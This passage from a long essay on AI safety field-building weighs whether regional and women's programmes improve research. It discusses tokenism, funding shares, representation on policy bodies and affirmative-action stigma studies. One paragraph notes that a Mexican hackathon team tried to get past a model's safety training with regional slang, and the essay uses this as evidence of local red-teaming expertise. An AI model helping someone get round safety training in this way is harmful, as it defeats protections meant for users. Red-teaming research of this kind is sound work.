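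By contrast, MATS's 2026 rubric for its largest track gave lower scores to people from distant fields. The two policies are based on incompatible guesses about who does good research.

Demographic differences may still affect what people choose to study. *Intersectional inequalities in science*, an analysis of millions of papers, finds a strong relationship between American scientists' race and gender and their research topics. In AI safety, women applying to MATS have leaned towards governance and men towards interpretability. Recruiting more women would therefore probably change the mix of research. Whether the new mix is better depends on which topics the field neglects, and demographic counts don't measure that.

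Another commenter replying to Larks discussed the seat belt example, and suggested that if nobody planning the research thought about pregnant women, the agenda itself was at fault, and that a mostly male field might overlook things about AI in the same way. The comparison is reasonable for work on how models treat their users, but much weaker for work on how a model represents a fact internally. The woman with five years in the field made a similar distinction between applied and fundamental research.

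### What AI safety itself can show

There is little direct evidence from AI safety. The most convincing examples involve language. Models are less safe in many languages than in the few that dominate their training, and someone who doesn't speak a language will struggle to test them in it. They can machine-translate a prompt, but they may not know how a local person would phrase a dangerous request, or notice that a fluent answer is harmful. The Mexican hackathon team that tried to get past a model's safety training with regional slang had an advantage that general ability could not replace. The Colombian team that gathered data on armed groups' drones had a similar advantage.

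For a known problem, a laboratory could hire a Mexican tester for a week, which is far cheaper than training a researcher. But a hired tester checks what someone else has thought to ask, whereas the team in Mexico came up with the question themselves. The examples are therefore decent evidence that regional programmes produce some projects that others would be unlikely to attempt. They are poor evidence about quality, since both were weekend projects and nobody has compared them with similar work from elsewhere.

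Other results fit the talent argument better. The Cape Town fellows could have done the same research in London, and Bogotá probably did well in the hackathon because of its strong applicants. Neither result is evidence that coming from an underrepresented region makes someone's research better or worse in general.

AI safety programmes are too small to settle on their own whether more diverse teams do better work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 between a team's diversity and the quality of its work, a study would need about 780 teams. A programme with six teams a round would need 130 rounds to reach that number. Detecting a correlation as small as Wallrich and colleagues' average for demographic diversity would take about 40,000 teams.

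Programmes could learn more, and much sooner, from the questions their participants choose. Reviewers could sort a few hundred project proposals by topic, without knowing which programme each came from, and mark those with questions they had not seen before. If proposals from regional or women's programmes differed in topic or were marked more often, a second group of reviewers could judge whether the new questions were worth pursuing.

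## The charge of tokenism

Even if regional and women's programmes lead to new research questions, the people who ask them may have no say in which ones the field pursues. Critics call this tokenism. They also use the word for two other complaints, and a programme can deserve one of the three but not the others.

The most familiar complaint is that an organisation includes a few members of a group so that it looks diverse. A second is that newcomers get places on courses and fellowships, but the same people as before decide what to study and whom to fund. A third is that an organisation invites one person and expects them to speak for a whole sex or continent. Offering more places could address the first complaint without giving anyone more influence, and a woman who does have influence may still find that colleagues treat her as the voice of all women.

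### Kanter's tokens and participation as decoration

The theory of tokenism comes from sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter's 1977 study of a large American corporation she called Indsco. According to Psych Safety's *Men and Women of the Corporation*, Kanter looked for the cause of tokenism in numbers rather than in people's characters. When one kind of person makes up about 15% or less of a group, those few become tokens. Colleagues notice everything they do, which puts them under pressure. The majority also exaggerates its differences from them and sees them more as examples of their group than as individuals.

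Women at MATS are not tokens by Kanter's measure, since they made up 28% of the women and men who passed in summer 2026. A single mentor's group could still fall below her threshold if, for example, it had one woman among seven fellows. Non-binary people were far below it, with 7 of the 278 passes over four rounds. In AI research generally, *Still a Man's World?* reports that women hold 13.82% of journals' editorial positions, just under the threshold.

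Later researchers doubted that numbers explain so much. Yoder's 1991 review found that the harms Kanter described affect only token women in occupations that people consider unsuitable for women. AI safety is a mostly male technical field, so women there may well experience these harms. Zimmer, in *Tokenism and Women in the Workplace*, criticises the hope that women's position will improve once there are enough of them. Raising women's share of a fellowship from 28% to 50% would not by itself put any woman in charge of a budget.

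*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) makes a modern version of the complaint about decoration, and calls the practice "participation-washing". It distinguishes three kinds of participation. In participation as work, people label data or correct a system's errors, often without pay or consent. In participation as consultation, designers ask people for their views during a short project, such as a workshop or hackathon. In participation as justice, designers and communities work together for years and both benefit. Consultation becomes decoration when the experts who hold a workshop ignore what people tell them.

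Sloane and colleagues write about designing AI products, so their categories only partly fit research training. A weekend hackathon is as short as a consultation, but the teams choose and carry out their own projects instead of commenting on someone else's. The hackathon becomes decorative if the organiser publicises the number of countries involved and then loses touch with the participants.

Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, describes the complaint about influence as a "paradox of participation", in which organisations can include more people from the Global South without redistributing money, agenda-setting or decision-making power. On this view, even a high number of participants doesn't refute the charge of tokenism.

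### Who makes these complaints about AI safety

*The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, written by an organiser in Nigeria, reports that people often react to the organiser's work with a polite pause, as if wondering whether it is really AI safety. It describes a field whose main texts come from Oxford and Berkeley and whose conferences take place in San Francisco and London. The organiser also sits in some international policy meetings, and finds that African delegations there have little technical support and almost no exposure to AI safety ideas. The main complaint is that African countries are present but ill-equipped to shape the rules.

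In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo of the policy research organisation Research ICT Africa separates model risks, such as a system that deceives people or helps someone build a weapon, from deployment risks, such as a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers. A model can pass every safety test in a laboratory and still do harm in a country without working courts or regulators. Orembo therefore thinks a seat at existing meetings is not enough, and wants African institutions that can test imported systems. At a United Nations dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, a delegate from Pakistan similarly objected that a small group of countries and companies writes the safety standards.

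Part of this dispute is about which subjects to prioritise. A funder who thinks that loss of control over advanced AI is the greatest danger may turn down a project on credit scoring whether it comes from Nairobi or London. That would be tokenistic only if the funder also advertised its African grantees as proof of balance. The charge is stronger when people from the region work on the funder's own priorities and still can't get support, as the Nigerian organiser says of their work on human oversight of AI.

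An exchange about Latin America shows how easily the two can be confused. In December 2022 a commenter asked Jaime Sevilla whether a grantmaker had given too little weight to the views of people in an applicant's own region. In *A digression about area-specific work in LatAm*, Sevilla replied that he had no great insight into the case, but suspected that the grantmaker overvalued general community-building over work on specific causes. He called this a reasonable thing to disagree about.

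*Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* describes a different problem with influence. American donors linked to effective altruism pay for nearly all the region's safety programmes, so local institutions are wary of looking like "appendages of someone else's agenda". The survey calls for Latin Americans to rework methods from the main centres. The best example is MiJaBench, a test in English and Portuguese from the Federal University of Goiás. It showed that how often a model refuses harmful requests can change sharply depending on which minority group they target.

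Some people suspect that the effective altruism movement has quietly given up on distant regions. According to *An Elephant in the Community Building room*, travel to a British or American effective altruism conference often costs about four times as much for someone from South Africa or India as for a local attendee. Its author thinks the community has probably already decided how much to invest in such regions, but complains that nobody has stated the decision. If that is right, funding a few conference places each year would be a token gesture, and an open statement of the policy would be more useful to the people concerned.

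The clearest example of the spokesperson problem is a Brookings (2025) webinar that was meant to widen the discussion. It opened by introducing a junior research scholar from ILINA as "representing Africa", a continent of 54 countries. The Caribbean, Southeast Asia and Latin America had one representative each, and a master's student represented Oceania. These labels encourage the audience to ask a junior researcher to speak for Africa, when her expertise is in her own research, though they were probably just a convenient way to introduce a series organised by region.

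Women in AI safety have publicly complained more about harassment and isolation than about tokenism. The Athena fellow who had begun to see the field as a "male thing" described something close to Kanter's account of how a majority makes a few people feel out of place, but she was praising a women's programme rather than accusing it of tokenism.

### Testing for real influence

Whether a programme is tokenistic is partly a matter of fact. Organisers and funders could publish five measures that would help outsiders judge.

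| Measure | What the available figures show |
|---|---|
| Share of a funder's spending | About $1 million for Latin America over several years, compared with $409 million from one funder in 2025 alone |
| Continuity of funding | Two of Latin America's best-known programmes have closed, while BAISH in Buenos Aires is growing |
| Paid staff | Many regional organisers are volunteers |
| Mentors, grantmakers and authors of agendas | Some agendas from the Global South, but no breakdown of grantmakers by gender or region |
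| People still in the field after two years | No figures for women's or regional programmes |

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) counts $409 million in public grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025. Over several years, the funder has given roughly $1 million for safety work in Latin America, about a quarter of one per cent of the 2025 total.

Latin America's share of credible applications would be a fairer benchmark than its share of the world's population, about 8%, because few people there have had the chance to train in the field. Coefficient could publish applications and grants by region, which would show whether it receives few good proposals or turns many down.

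At least one large European funder, the Astralis Foundation, makes AI safety capacity and cooperation in Asia one of its main aims. The foundation, a British non-profit, expects to give about $100 million in 2026 and supports the Singapore AI Safety Hub. It also funds work in Europe and does not publish how much goes to each region. It accepts no unsolicited requests, so organisers its staff have never heard of have little chance of a grant.

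A funder's administrative decisions can also unintentionally narrow access. In September 2026 Coefficient moved its career transition funding to BlueDot, which cannot send money to India or China. If Coefficient's own scheme could pay people in those countries, they lost a possible source of support.

More foreign money would improve a region's share of spending but could deepen its dependence on foreign donors, so continuity matters. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, effective altruist groups across Latin America lost funding for outreach. Athena also went more than a year and a half between rounds. A grant that guarantees two salaries for three years would give local organisers more independence than a larger grant for a single event.

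The number of paid staff is a good sign of whether a funder expects a programme to last. The Nigerian organiser knew of at most ten people doing AI safety work in Africa, most of them alongside other jobs. That was probably an underestimate, since the organiser accepted in the comments that more was going on than they had realised. Still, Manifund estimates that Coefficient alone has the equivalent of 75 full-time staff working on AI. In Bogotá, too, the group was limited mainly by how many evenings its organiser could work unpaid.

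Outsiders can learn little about who makes the grants. Lightcone Commons, a new scheme with an expected first round of about $45 million, names its 15 evaluators. Two of the 12 people who recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026 were anonymous. Names are a poor guide to gender or nationality, so to show who their evaluators are, funders would have to ask them and publish totals. They could do this without identifying anyone, and fellowships could do the same for their mentors.

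There is more evidence on research agendas. *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes an African AI safety institute, tests in at least 25 African languages and an annual forum under the African Union. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) describes a September 2025 webinar where researchers discussed the agenda. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* reports on a network with five projects of its own, including multilingual tests and guidelines for governments that buy AI systems. People in these regions evidently have ideas about what to study, but a harder test of inclusion is whether funders pay for that research.

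International bodies have a mixed record on inclusion. Rwanda co-chaired a preparatory working group for the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, but Nalwoga, writing for the African digital policy organisation CIPESA, found African voices largely absent from the summit's high-level sessions. Only two African heads of state attended. Some of that absence may have been the governments' own choice, and Nalwoga accepts that limited money and weak coordination also keep African countries away.

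Africans do much better on the UN's scientific panel on AI, where they hold eight of the 40 seats, or 20%, slightly more than Africa's share of the world's population. iAfrikan's *The Quiet Rise of African Intelligence* stresses that the eight differ in discipline and point of view. One works on the mathematics of machine learning, another on how algorithms influence behaviour and a third on software for African languages. According to Orembo, the panel's preliminary report found that AI risks fall disproportionately on the Global South, citing systems that mistranslate "antibiotics" as "insecticides". This is the kind of finding one would expect if the eight members had some influence on the text, though it does not show how much they had.

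The number of participants still in the field after two years would be the best evidence of lasting support. Women's and regional programmes could publish this number, as BlueDot did for its 2022 course.

### Whether special programmes mark people as less able

Some people worry instead that real help can harm those who receive it. An employer who knows that a programme was open only to women may assume that its graduates could not have got in elsewhere, and the graduates may come to suspect the same.

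The best evidence comes from research on affirmative action, policies that give underrepresented groups extra help in getting or advancing in jobs. Leslie, Mayer and Kravitz's *The Stigma of Affirmative Action* combined 45 studies covering 6,432 people, according to George Mason University's *Affirmative Action Policies Can Increase Scrutiny for New Hires* (2014). It measured how such policies affected views of the people they were meant to help.

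| Outcome | Correlation in others' judgements | Correlation in people's own results |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | −0.27 | −0.22 |
| Warmth | −0.28 | Not measured |
| Mood | Not measured | −0.28 |
| Rated performance | −0.23 | −0.32 |
| Objective performance | Not measured | −0.19 |

Leslie and colleagues say that beneficiaries seem less competent because people take extra help as a sign that a group has low status, and tend to assume that low-status groups are less able. Beneficiaries seem less warm because colleagues resent people whom a policy helps to compete with them. This could matter in AI safety, where competition for jobs is stiff. Beneficiaries' own performance suffers partly because they doubt themselves and expect others to stereotype them.

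A correlation of −0.19 with objective performance corresponds to a gap of about 0.39 standard deviations between two groups of equal size, which is large compared with the possible benefits of recruitment. In the earlier example of a fellowship that attracts 30% more applicants, newcomers of equal ability took 23% of the places and average performance rose by about 0.06 standard deviations. If stigma lowered every newcomer's performance by 0.39 standard deviations, the average would fall by 0.09, which is more than the gain.

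That calculation is close to a worst case, because those newcomers got in by open competition, so their colleagues would have little reason to doubt them. Leslie and colleagues found stigma both with policies that favour a less qualified candidate and with policies that only break ties, but they had too few studies to estimate the effect of outreach alone. Most AI safety initiatives are closer to outreach. Athena restricts its own places, but its fellows then apply to MATS or for jobs on the same terms as everyone else.

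Most of the studies were also laboratory experiments. Of the 20 that measured how competent other people thought the beneficiaries were, only three were done in real workplaces. Those three found a correlation of −0.39, compared with −0.25 in the laboratory, so the stigma does not seem to be confined to laboratories, though three studies are too few to show that it is worse at work. The experiments also can't show whether a woman would be better off without the programme, since she might prefer a job in which some colleagues doubt her to no job in the field.

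University of Michigan's *How companies can minimize the stigma of affirmative action* (2014) reports that Leslie and colleagues recommend running these policies better rather than scrapping them, and studying their benefits, such as senior role models. The obvious step for an AI safety programme is to publish its standards and results. Women and men pass MATS's selection at about the same rate, so colleagues have no good reason to think that a female fellow met a lower standard. Athena could publish how its alumni fare in open competitions.

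### The organisers' replies

Organisers can fairly reply that every programme starts small. The *LATAM Research Fellowship* announcement sought only seven mentors, called the plan an early-stage idea and asked readers to point out its flaws. An organisation that wanted only to look inclusive would have little reason to invite that criticism. The lack of influence is also partly due to how new the programmes are. Latin America's oldest safety programmes date from 2022, and someone who took their first course that year would rarely be ready to direct a research agenda or a grant fund by 2026.

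This defence gets weaker as a programme ages. A pilot could state at the start what it expects to have after three years, such as one paid organiser, two local mentors and a former participant on the selection panel. If it then runs a fourth round with volunteers and the same outside mentors, critics will have a much stronger case. Funders share the responsibility, because organisers can't fund salaries by themselves.

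Organisers also argue that visible examples encourage others to enter the field. A student in Lagos who sees an African researcher on a UN panel may apply for a fellowship she would otherwise have ignored. This is plausible, though most experiments with role models measured reactions within two weeks rather than effects on careers. If so, an invitation made partly for show can still do some good.

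Tokenism harms the person on display, just as Kanter's tokens suffered from being too visible. Organisers can reduce this harm by inviting more than one person from a region, so that they can disagree with each other, and by introducing each by their research subject. A webinar host could also let speakers choose between regional and general questions, as ILINA does with its fellows.
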